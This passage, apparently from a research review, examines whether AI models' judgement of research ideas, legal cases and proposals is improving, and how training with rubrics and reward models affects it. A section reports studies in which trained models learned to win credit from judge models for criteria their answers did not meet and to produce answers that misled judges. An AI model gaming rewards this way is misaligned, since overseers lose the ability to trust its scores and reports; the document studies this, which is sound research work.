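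In law, accuracy rises more clearly with model size, but the task fits the forecast less well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, gave models the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked for the prison sentence, which they sorted into ten ranges. On one set of 1,698 cases, accuracy for four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from smallest to largest, was 15%, 14%, 28% and 37%. On a larger dataset, it rose from 11% to 38%.

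A court's sentence is a decision about a case, though, not a rating of anyone's work. It also depends partly on fixed thresholds. In Hunan province, for instance, a fraud of 50,000 yuan counts as "huge" and carries a longer term. Much older and simpler programs that match patterns of words, trained on about 66,000 past cases, scored 33% to 35% on the first dataset and about 42% on the second. The largest Qwen3 model therefore did only about as well as these programs. It may have beaten the smaller versions because it had learned the usual sentence for each offence, rather than because it assessed the facts better.

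### Novelty, soundness and style

Judge models can also have different preferences from experts. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, introduced RQ-Bench, a set of the research questions behind 746 computer science papers. They gave language models the earlier work each paper built on and asked for five new questions. In 50 cases, two experts and two judge models compared the paper's own question with GPT-5.5's best one and decided which was less obvious.

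| Who is judging | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |

The two experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, and the judge models agreed with each other in 52%. An expert and a judge model agreed in only 22% to 40%. But the experts agreed partly because both usually favoured the authors. Kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.21 between the experts, 0.09 between the judge models, and 0.03 to 0.06 between an expert and a judge model.

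There is therefore strong evidence that experts and models lean in opposite directions, but only weak evidence that experts can reliably pick out the less obvious question in a particular case. With 50 cases, even the experts' kappa of 0.21 is uncertain, so we don't have a firm estimate of expert performance to use as the target when forecasting when models will match experts on this task.

The scoring method probably exaggerates the judge models' preference for GPT-5.5's questions, since it compares the best of five from GPT-5.5 with a single question from the authors. If all six were equally good, one of GPT-5.5's would rank first five times out of six. But this can't explain why the experts still preferred the authors' question.

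The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the earlier papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro could detect this flaw when asked about it directly. It rated how closely each question was tied to its sources on a scale from 0 to 3, and its average rating was 0.47 for the authors' questions and between 1.00 and 1.55 for each of six models' questions. It could therefore apply the criterion, but it apparently gave it little weight when judging novelty. The legal studies showed the same distinction between applying criteria and choosing them.

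Judge models also preferred questions written by stronger models. Both judges rated the best question from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters as less obvious than the authors' question in 20% of cases, and GPT-5.5's best in 49%. The experts rated only GPT-5.5's questions, so nobody knows whether they would have seen the same improvement, even though a plot of the judges' figures against the strength of the writer would look like a trend towards expert research taste.

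*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower judgement: whether a proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. The researchers extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR and removed the results. They used reviewers' soundness scores to classify proposals as sound or unsound, leaving out those with middling scores. On average, 12 models approved 74% of the unsound proposals.

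Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, because the reviewers had seen the finished papers and knew about problems that appeared only during the experiments. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the data don't show how often researchers agree with each other, which would give a ceiling for the models' agreement with them.

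The optimism depended heavily on the instructions. When Ho and colleagues told the models to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong, false approvals fell to 20%, but the models recognised only 36% of the sound proposals, down from 92%. This also affects any trend across generations of models. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts sound and unsound proposals equally, for an older and a newer model from each of two companies:

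| Model | Unsound proposals rejected, standard instructions | Balanced accuracy, standard instructions | Balanced accuracy, strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.5% | 52.2% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.8% | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |

Both newer models are better than their predecessors with standard instructions but worse with strict ones, under which GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. The instructions change how much evidence a model requires before it approves a proposal, which is separate from how well it can tell sound proposals from unsound ones.

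We can estimate the second ability, telling sound proposals from unsound ones, by assuming that a model forms an impression of each proposal and that these impressions follow bell curves of equal width for the two kinds. The results with standard instructions then imply that GPT-4o would rank a sound proposal above an unsound one 69% of the time, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 77%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%. By this estimate, OpenAI's models improved and Google's barely did. GPT-5.4 was also no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at telling the two kinds apart, although it rejected nearly five times as many unsound proposals. The strict instructions give somewhat different estimates, so the bell-curve assumption is only approximate. Asking models to rank pairs of proposals would measure the ability directly.

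Scores can also rise without better work if judge models are sensitive to style. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced *SciStyleBench* to test for this. According to Liu and colleagues, the benchmark changes an idea's presentation while keeping its scientific content the same. The test would be worth repeating on each new generation of judge models. Wang and colleagues' larger models depended less on length, so sensitivity to style may shrink with scale, but their evidence comes from votes on answers to technical questions, which are very different from reviews of research ideas.

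### Which fields have a series to extend

Extending a trend requires several models that judged the same items under the same instructions, a measure of how well experts agree on those items, and a way to place the models in time. None of the fields covered here has all three.

| What the models judged | Models compared | Change in agreement | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research ideas | Five models of different strength | Correlation from 0.43 to 0.59 | 0.57 |
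| Soundness of proposals | Older and newer models | Up or down, depending on instructions | Unknown |
| Coherence of counterspeech | Small and large models | Kappa from 0.16 to 0.21 | Unknown |
| Public preferences between answers | Two sizes of one model | Accuracy from 66.8% to 68.9% | Unknown |
| Prison sentences | Four sizes of one model | Accuracy from 15% to 37% | Unknown |
| Answers, given a reference | 54 models | No clear rise with size or newness | Kappa of 0.80 |
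| Novelty of research questions | Two models | Single reading | Kappa of about 0.21 |

Research ideas come closest to supporting a prediction of when models will match experts. Stronger models agree more with experts about these ideas, and the experts' agreement with one another could serve as the level for models to reach, once Liu and colleagues clarify what they compared. Agreement rises most for prison sentences, but it does not measure how well models judge quality there. In the other fields, the change is small, absent or dependent on the method. In 2025, models marked legal and financial answers against an expert's list of criteria about as well as experts did, but this result does not show how agreement changes as models get stronger.

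Researchers could easily fill the gap for research ideas without collecting new expert ratings. The experts have already scored the 72 ideas, so researchers could run models from 2024 and 2025 on them with the same instructions and plot agreement against release date. The older models can't have seen the ideas in training. With only 72 ideas, each year's agreement figure would be imprecise, but together the figures would give a direct estimate of how fast models are improving at this kind of judgement.

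## Judgement tested by results and in research work

A model's agreement with experts cannot show whether the experts are right. One way to find out is to have models and experts predict a result that can be checked later, such as which of two methods will do better in an experiment. Another is to ask the people who use a model's work whether they find it useful.

### Predicting which idea will work

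*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge could predict which of two ideas from conference papers had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks, without seeing the results. A pair might be two methods for tricking a model into breaking its safety rules. At least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs appeared after June 2024, when the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

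GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, even with a program that searched earlier papers for relevant findings. After training on 6,000 older pairs, it scored 77%. The same training raised the much older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the gain depended on which model was trained.

A paper's own method usually beats the methods it is compared with, so a model could score well just by spotting the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead the model either. On a set of 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had already tested, accuracy was 63.6%, lower than 77%, but the set is too small to show how much accuracy falls on unpublished work.

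For the human comparison, 25 researchers in language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five voting on each pair. They had written an average of 19 papers each and spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

| Who is judging | Accuracy on the 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 64.4% |

The model got 29 pairs right and the experts' majority vote got 22. Two equally good judges with independent errors would differ by that much about one time in seven, so this gap is only weak evidence that the model is better. The evidence that the experts were doing little more than guessing is stronger. Wen and colleagues report that individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, and compare this with agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts towards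 the majority, so even five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time on average.

The 60% figure for the best experts also overstates their skill, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic using the same pairs. With about nine pairs to a topic, the best of five people guessing at random would get about 69%. The experts may have done worse than that because they shared a mistaken preference. Wen and colleagues found that people often favoured the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one.

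A model has therefore probably outperformed experts on this task, but only because the experts' accuracy was close to chance. The 77% result is more informative because it shows that the descriptions of two ideas contain usable evidence about which will work, though it doesn't show that the model can tell which idea was worth trying.

The closest repetition with a stronger model is *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), which used 11,488 pairs of ideas drawn from public leaderboards that rank methods by benchmark score. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training. A model with only eight billion parameters scored 77.1% after training on such pairs, and 71.4% when trained to explain its reasoning before answering.

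The two studies' results for models without special training, 51.9% and then 61.1% a year later, are not good evidence of a trend because the studies used different pairs. Wen and colleagues compared ideas only within a paper, because methods in different papers may differ in their data or settings. Mule and colleagues compared ideas across papers and left out pairs with very close scores. They also divided their main training and test sets by idea instead of by date, so GPT-5's training data may include some of the test papers and their results.

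The scoring rule also made the comparison harder for the model than for the experts, who answered only once. Wen and colleagues showed the model each pair twice, in both orders, and counted it as wrong if its answer changed. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random both times scores 25%, not 50%. If GPT-4.1 contradicted itself on a quarter of the pairs, it would have been right on 69% of the others, and its score would be about 64% with half credit for the contradictions. GPT-4.1 may therefore have been better than chance before any training, and a newer model could gain several points just by answering more consistently.

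The trained models' scores show no rise either, at 77.0% in 2025 and 77.1% in 2026, though the 2026 model is small. Training on past results raised GPT-4.1's score by 25 points without a new generation of models. A forecaster who plotted trained and untrained models together could get almost any slope.

Running new models on Wen and colleagues' pairs would not solve the problem, because the papers may be in those models' training data. For an unbiased series, researchers would need to collect new pairs for each generation of models and show that these pairs were as hard as the old ones.

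### Ideas rated before and after the experiment

Si and colleagues ran two studies comparing an AI agent's ideas with those of expert researchers. In the first, the agent generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Experts who did not know where the ideas came from rated the agent's as more novel than the researchers'.

The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), tested whether the ideas worked. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and assigned each an idea at random, written either by an expert or by the agent. The researchers carried out the projects, and reviewers then scored the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps the reasoning of published studies as graphs, lists how the scores changed:

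| Quality scored | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored higher on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher, 4.78 to 4.13, but this difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead is stronger than the evidence that the human ideas turned out better.

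The human ideas lost almost nothing on effectiveness when reviewers judged them as finished projects. This suggests that the AI ideas' scores didn't fall just because reviewers are stricter when they can see the experiments and no longer have to speculate. Si and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the people carrying out the projects caused the drop by changing the ideas.

Part of the reason may be that the agent picked a few ideas from thousands of candidates, which favours ideas that look good as well as ideas that are good. If the ranking program favours the same features as the human reviewers, the chosen ideas will get high ratings at first and lower ratings once someone runs the experiment. A person who proposes one idea has had much less opportunity to select for appearance.

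This is a problem for any forecast based on agreement with experts, because a judge model that exactly matched the experts' first ratings would have made the same mistake about the AI ideas. In InsightPro, for example, the experts rated AI-written ideas that nobody had yet carried out, so some of GPT-6 Astra's agreement with them might be agreement on errors of this kind.

The human ideas' steady average doesn't show that experts judged them well. Effectiveness scores could average about 4.8 both times even if half the ideas rose and half fell. To measure the experts' judgement, researchers would have to correlate each idea's first rating with its later one, separately for human and AI ideas.

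*The Ideation–Execution Gap* covers ideas from only one AI agent, so it can't show a trend. Repeating the study with a stronger model would be valuable, because that model's ideas might lose less of their score when carried out, but dozens of researchers would again have to complete a project each. It would take less work to give today's judge models the original ideas without the results and see whether they predict the drop in scores. This would work only with models whose training data did not mention the study.

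### METR's judgement tasks

METR tests judgement by asking its staff whether a model's work is useful to them. In the update of 20 November 2026 by Kinniment and colleagues, which also reported the 27-hour time horizon, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers would score. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful.

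METR also reports in the same account that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is compatible with the previous statement if METR's bar for an acceptable design is lower than its bar for a useful one. In that case, Opus 5.5 can produce a competent evaluation that METR would still have no reason to run.

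Designing an evaluation involves both producing work and judging it, so a model might fail because it cannot tell a good design from a bad one or because it cannot think of a good one. METR's other task, scoring philosophical arguments, is closer to quality judgement, and models did worse than people at it. Philosophy has neither automatic checks nor results that arrive later, so there is little to train on except the opinions of other readers.

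The two verbal grades indicate the direction of progress but not its rate. They don't show whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" was larger than the step that remains, and METR's staff may have changed their standards during the year. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

METR's tests of individual models show a similar contrast. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. These are decisions about what matters, which is also where the human rights lawyers disagreed most. But these poor choices come from one task, and METR describes them in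 a single sentence.

METR (2026) reported that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better at verifiable tasks than an earlier Claude model, Fable 5.1. METR based this mainly on a task that involves speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. It thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Neither conclusion shows whether the model had become better at choosing measures of success.

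### Measurements inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe how their models do on work their employees need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) tracks how much researchers use coding agents, how they spend their time, how much code they produce and how many experiments they run. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents working without human help finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

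The results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for the inference system, which runs finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agent computing in a day, which suggests that they find the agents useful despite the failures. This spending is weak evidence about the agents' judgement, since a researcher who makes all the important choices could spend just as much.

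*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. A company could see no significant acceleration because its models lack judgement, or because experiments still have to wait for chips.

Naam argues that such data discredit forecasts based on benchmarks. In addition to the gaps at 80% success noted above (33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google), he estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

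An agent with a 12-minute horizon succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks and nearly half of those that take two to four hours, so it can still be useful for longer work. But the difference from the benchmark figures is large. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score them.

### What could explain the gap

Naam's post lists three replies to his argument: the ECI may be the wrong index, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data, and some tasks that employees assign may be impossible.

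Most of the gap remains without the ECI in the calculation, assuming that the two companies' models are about as capable as the best public ones. In METR's own measurements, the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. If the horizon at 80% success is still about a fifth of that, it is 5.4 hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's internal figure and 36 times Google's.

Anthropic's lead also cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because these compare OpenAI's and Google's internal results with benchmark estimates for their own models. It could explain why the ratios rise to 133 and 177 when Naam uses the leading models instead. Anthropic's internal horizon might also be much closer to its benchmark horizon, but there is not enough public evidence to tell. METR's report on Anthropic is heavily redacted, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible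 interpretations.

Impossible tasks have a large effect on time horizons. An employee might ask an agent to fix a fault in another team's system, or to implement an idea that can't work. If 20% of tasks are like this, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length, so even the most capable agent has an 80% horizon of zero.

We can estimate the effect with METR's success curve if we assume that the share of impossible tasks is the same at every length. Multiplying OpenAI's 12 minutes by 33 gives a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours at 80% success, which implies about 33 hours at 50%.

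| Assumption | Success on 12-minute tasks | Success on 3-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 33-hour horizon, every task possible | 99% | 89% |
| 33-hour horizon, 19% of tasks impossible | 80% | 72% |
| 3.3-hour horizon, 13% of tasks impossible | 80% | 45% |
| OpenAI's internal results | 80% | 46% |

Impossible tasks can explain only part of the 33-fold gap between the 80% horizons of 6.6 hours and 12 minutes. If 19% of tasks were impossible, that would produce the whole gap, but agents would then finish 72% of three-hour tasks, and OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of tasks of about that length. To match both the 12-minute horizon and the 46% success rate, the horizon on possible tasks has to be about ten times shorter than the benchmark suggests. Something other than impossible tasks would have to explain that factor of ten, leaving impossible tasks to account for a factor of about three.

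This split is only an illustration, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can always match two results. Longer tasks may also be impossible more often. But if impossibility explained everything, nearly half of the three-hour tasks would be impossible, which seems too many for work that employees chose to assign.

The ratio at 80% success is also unstable. Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from about 2 to 30 minutes, and both companies' internal horizons fall in that range. If the same is true of the companies' own tasks, a small change in the success rate could move the horizon from one end of the range to the other, and the ratio for OpenAI from about 200 to about 13. Comparing horizons at 50% success avoids this problem. On the last set of assumptions in the table, the ratio at 50% is about 14, so more than half of the 33-fold ratio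 comes from using 80% success instead of 50%.

Errors in METR's human completion times are probably too small to explain the rest, since even the large systematic error that ErnestScribbler tested changed time horizons by only a factor of 2.3.

Missing context could explain much more. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that benchmark tasks are well defined and self-contained, while tasks at work depend on one another and are sometimes unclear. An employee knows why the team abandoned an earlier approach and whom to ask about a strange result. Agents usually have to work this out from the files or do without it.

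METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff, which suggests how large the effect might be. METR's benchmark times mostly come from people new to a task. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own employees would need, a one-hour task there might take 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale. That difference would be enough to explain the remaining factor of ten without any weakness in judgement.

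An agent still needs judgement as well as information to work out what an unclear request means, or to notice that a task is impossible and say so early. Giving it every document in the company would not help if it could not tell which ones mattered.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) offers a way to separate the two causes. METR used tasks from large open-source projects whose developers discuss their work in public. It read every task description and judged that an agent needed no private knowledge to solve any of them. It also compared automatic scoring with an overall assessment of the work. When an agent's code passes the tests on such a task but falls short in other ways, missing context is unlikely to be the reason. AI companies could apply the same method to their internal tasks, and could also have a capable newcomer attempt a sample with exactly the information the agent received.

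For now, the gap shows that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do in a company, but not how far their judgement lags. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is a further reason for caution, because agents did far better at deciding whether a training run looks healthy than at writing code. One might expect the opposite if poor judgement were the main problem, though the checks may have been easier because they were shorter or more routine.

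## Whether training on checkable tasks improves judgement

Judgement could fall behind the general trend. Much of the progress in reasoning models, which have improved faster than ordinary ones, comes from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as mathematics. Judgement will keep up only if the skill models gain on those tasks carries over to it, or if developers find another way to score judgement in training.

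### How a model learns from a checkable task

Suppose a model is learning to solve equations, and the answer to one of them is 42. The model writes eight solutions. A program reads the final answer of each, gives 1 point for 42 and 0 for anything else, and compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. It limits the size of each adjustment, and the updated model then attempts more problems.

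Researchers call this method GRPO. It needs only scores, not worked solutions, but the model learns nothing when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, because every advantage is then zero. It also needs many scores. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used a related method to train a small model on 5,000 mathematics problems. The run required scores for about 61,000 answers and took 2.6 hours on eight chips. Scoring 61,000 research proposals at ten minutes each would take an expert about five years of full-time work.

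Carrying out the proposals would give a more reliable score than an expert's opinion. But *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is slow and expensive, and could be unethical in medicine. Experts are quicker, but they disagree. A judge model is quick and cheap, but its score relies on the kind of judgement that developers want to improve.

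Developers can train a model to judge proposals instead of writing them. They show it two proposals, ask which is better, and reward it when its choice matches a label. A program can easily check the match, but someone or something has to supply the label, and the model learns to predict that label whether or not it reflects quality.

### Rubrics as rewards

One substitute for a mechanical check is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model can mark as met or not met. The reward is a weighted average:

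reward = Σ(weight × met) ÷ Σ(weights)

Here "met" is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one scores 1.3 ÷ 2.0, or 0.65. In another version, the judge model read the criteria and their importance, then gave the answer a single mark out of ten.

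They used the single-mark version to train a model with seven billion parameters on about 3,500 medical questions. They then tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, which marks answers against criteria written by physicians. The same judge model supplied the rewards throughout, but it had different guidance:

| What the judge model had to go on | Score after training |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
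| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training worked much better when the judge had a rubric telling it what to look for. Model-written rubrics worked as well as the physicians' only when the model had a reference answer, so some of the expertise still came from outside the model. The test probably favours rubric training somewhat, because it also scores answers against a list of criteria.

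Goel and colleagues applied the idea to research plans. A model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and a list of ten things a good plan should include. The model being trained was given only the goal, while a frozen copy of it graded the plans using the list. The copy was no more capable than the model being trained, but checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one. In a study that took 225 hours of experts' time, machine-learning researchers preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the items on the lists.

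Models can also learn to get credit from the judge for criteria their answers don't meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) took the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met and measured what share of them three stronger judge models all marked as unmet. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. Often the judge accepted an answer that supplied only one of the two things a criterion required. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

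Training with a stronger judge did not solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. When the three reference models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material, probably because listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong.

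The experts in Goel and colleagues' study preferred the trained model, so rubric training does not always make work worse. This is probably in part because they limited the length of the plans after early runs produced much longer ones. Goel and colleagues also had the grader check each part of a plan for general faults such as vagueness. But the two studies also differ in subject, and Mahmoud and colleagues used models to make the final judgement.

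That reliance is a weakness, because judge models share errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained against reasoning judges learned to produce a kind of answer that misled those judges and also earned high scores from other judge models. A rising score from a second, stronger judge therefore does not prove that the work has improved.

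### Reward models trained on preferences

Rubrics require somebody to state the criteria. A reward model avoids this by learning from choices. People see two pieces of work, A and B, and pick one. The reward model gives each a number, rA and rB, and predicts the choice with this formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability is 50% if the two numbers are equal, 73% if A's is one point higher, and 88% if A's is two points higher. Training adjusts the model to make people's choices as probable as possible under the formula. Developers can then use the numbers as rewards for another model, usually with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

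The formula cannot separate quality from anything else that influences raters' choices. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good essays 73% of the time. The reward model will learn to score the longer essay one point higher, and a model trained on those scores will learn to write longer essays. Collecting more choices from the same raters would only measure their bias more precisely.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested how much reward models depend on grammar, factual accuracy and length by pairing pieces of writing that did not differ in these respects. Standard reward models, which output a score directly, identified the preferred piece only 52.7% of the time. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first did about 29 percentage points better, so the pieces did differ in other ways that a model could detect.

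A judge that is more accurate can still be less useful for training other models. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied creative writing, using Reddit votes as the original labels. They trained a large reference judge, which agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs of texts, and then trained smaller judges to match it. Judges that reasoned before answering matched the reference judge more often than judges that answered at once. But when the researchers used the small judges to train other models to write stories, the judges that answered at once produced better writers in seven of eight comparisons, according to the reference judge.

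In one of these runs, the writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. By that point, a writer trained by an untrained version of the same judge was at 542. The reasoning judge had learned from human-written stories, and as the writer's style changed, the judge had to compare stories unlike any it had seen. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so they did not isolate the effect of reasoning. Their reference judge is also only a model of Reddit votes. Still, their result undermines the assumption, common in forecasts of rapid progress, that a judge with a higher benchmark score will necessarily train a better model.

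### Citations and experimental results

Later outcomes, such as citations, can supply training labels in place of people's opinions. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* used 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and year, where one paper in each pair had many more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts and reasoned about them, and GRPO rewarded it for choosing the more cited paper. The largest Qwen3 model trained this way improved its accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, which had no such training.

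Some of the improvement may come from more consistent choices instead of better judgement. As in Wen and colleagues' test, a choice counted only if the model made it again when the order of the papers was reversed. The smallest model's score rose from 5.3% before training to 61.9% afterwards. To score as low as 5.3%, it must have changed its choice when the order changed on most pairs.

Citations measure attention as well as merit, so the model may have learned what is popular. In follow-up tests, the large model improved from 76.8% to 88.5% on pairs of conference submissions whose review scores differed, which suggests that it had learned something reviewers value. It improved from 78.1% to 86.3% on pairs that differed in online attention, as expected if it had learned popularity. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* also compared papers matched by topic, or by author and institution, and the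 gains were still 8 to 12 points. The model had therefore learned more than which laboratories and subjects attract citations, but it could still have relied on catchy titles or fashionable methods.

Experimental results are harder to confuse with popularity, and training on them greatly improved GPT-4.1's predictions in Wen and colleagues' study. But these results exist only for ideas that someone has tested, and they don't show which ideas were worth testing.

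### Passing the experts who supply the labels

A model trained on experts' labels can become a better judge than the experts themselves, because it can avoid the errors peculiar to each one, though not the errors they share. It can't predict an individual expert's random mistakes from the work being judged, so its best guess at the next label is what the average expert would say.

In the earlier example, 60% of the variance in each expert's scores was common to all of them. Suppose that two-thirds of this common part is true quality and one-third is a shared liking for fashionable topics. A single expert's scores then correlate with true quality at √0.40, or 0.63, and averaging more experts improves the figure up to a limit:

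| Number of experts averaged | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 0.82 |

With enough labels, a model could approach 0.82 and clearly surpass any one of the experts who labelled its training data, even if only one expert had labelled each item. It could not go higher, because it would also have learned the experts' liking for fashion. Training on real outcomes can raise the limit, but only if those outcomes don't have the same bias, and citations probably do.

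Gong and colleagues provide the best test of whether a model can learn more from a field's collective record than its individual experts know. They reduced recent articles to short pitches that gave the research question and theory but not the results or the journal. They asked models and people which of four tiers each article's journal belonged to. In management research, the people included 48 journal editors and editorial board members.

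| Who is judging | Correct tier, 120 management articles |
|---|---|
| Average of 11 leading models | 31.1% |
| Average expert | 36.2% |
| Majority of experts, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Small model trained on 4,479 past articles | 59.2% |

Guessing would score 25%. The trained model had only four billion parameters, so its advantage came from the labels rather than general capability. Journal decisions combine the views of many editors and reviewers over many years, so they can contain more information than any one expert's opinion.

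Part of the gap may come from where people and models drew the boundaries between tiers. The experts hardly agreed on exact tiers but agreed moderately on which articles were better, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the articles in a single tier. Training helped much less when models only had to choose the better of two pitches than when they assigned tiers. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 76.0% to 84.3%, while three leading models scored 74% to 79% without it. The experts did not take the paired test, so we can't tell how far behind they would have been.

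The trained models also learned to predict where articles appear, which is different from judging the quality of the articles. Standards also change, and a model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent ones, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. A model that learns from a field's past decisions can predict the next ones better than the field's experts and still be slow to recognise good work of a kind the field used to reject.

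### Whether gains carry over

Some people expect judgement to improve as a by-product of general ability. Noticing that a proposal lacks a control group, or that a legal argument contradicts itself, takes the same careful reasoning as solving a hard problem. If training on mathematics strengthens that reasoning, it should also improve judgement. Others expect judgement to improve only where training includes feedback on it. A model can follow every step of two sound proposals and still be unable to judge which matters more, however much mathematics it has trained on.

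Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, give the first view some support. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics alone. With reinforcement learning, its average score on four tests of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. When they instead trained it to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, the average fell to 29.0% or lower. The effect of training on checkable tasks therefore depends on the training method. The support for the first view is limited, because none of the four tests measures quality judgement, and about 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the conversation test, on which the original model had scored 10%.

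Yin and colleagues came closer by testing the quality of answers to open-ended requests. They trained the same small model in several ways, each with 5,000 prompts, and had a judge model compare its answers with those of a fixed rival. The last two columns give the share of comparisons it won on two sets of requests:

| Training | Mathematics test | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 26.5% | 4.3% |
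| Mathematics, scored by a program | 79.8% | 64.2% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8% | 65.8% | 34.3% |
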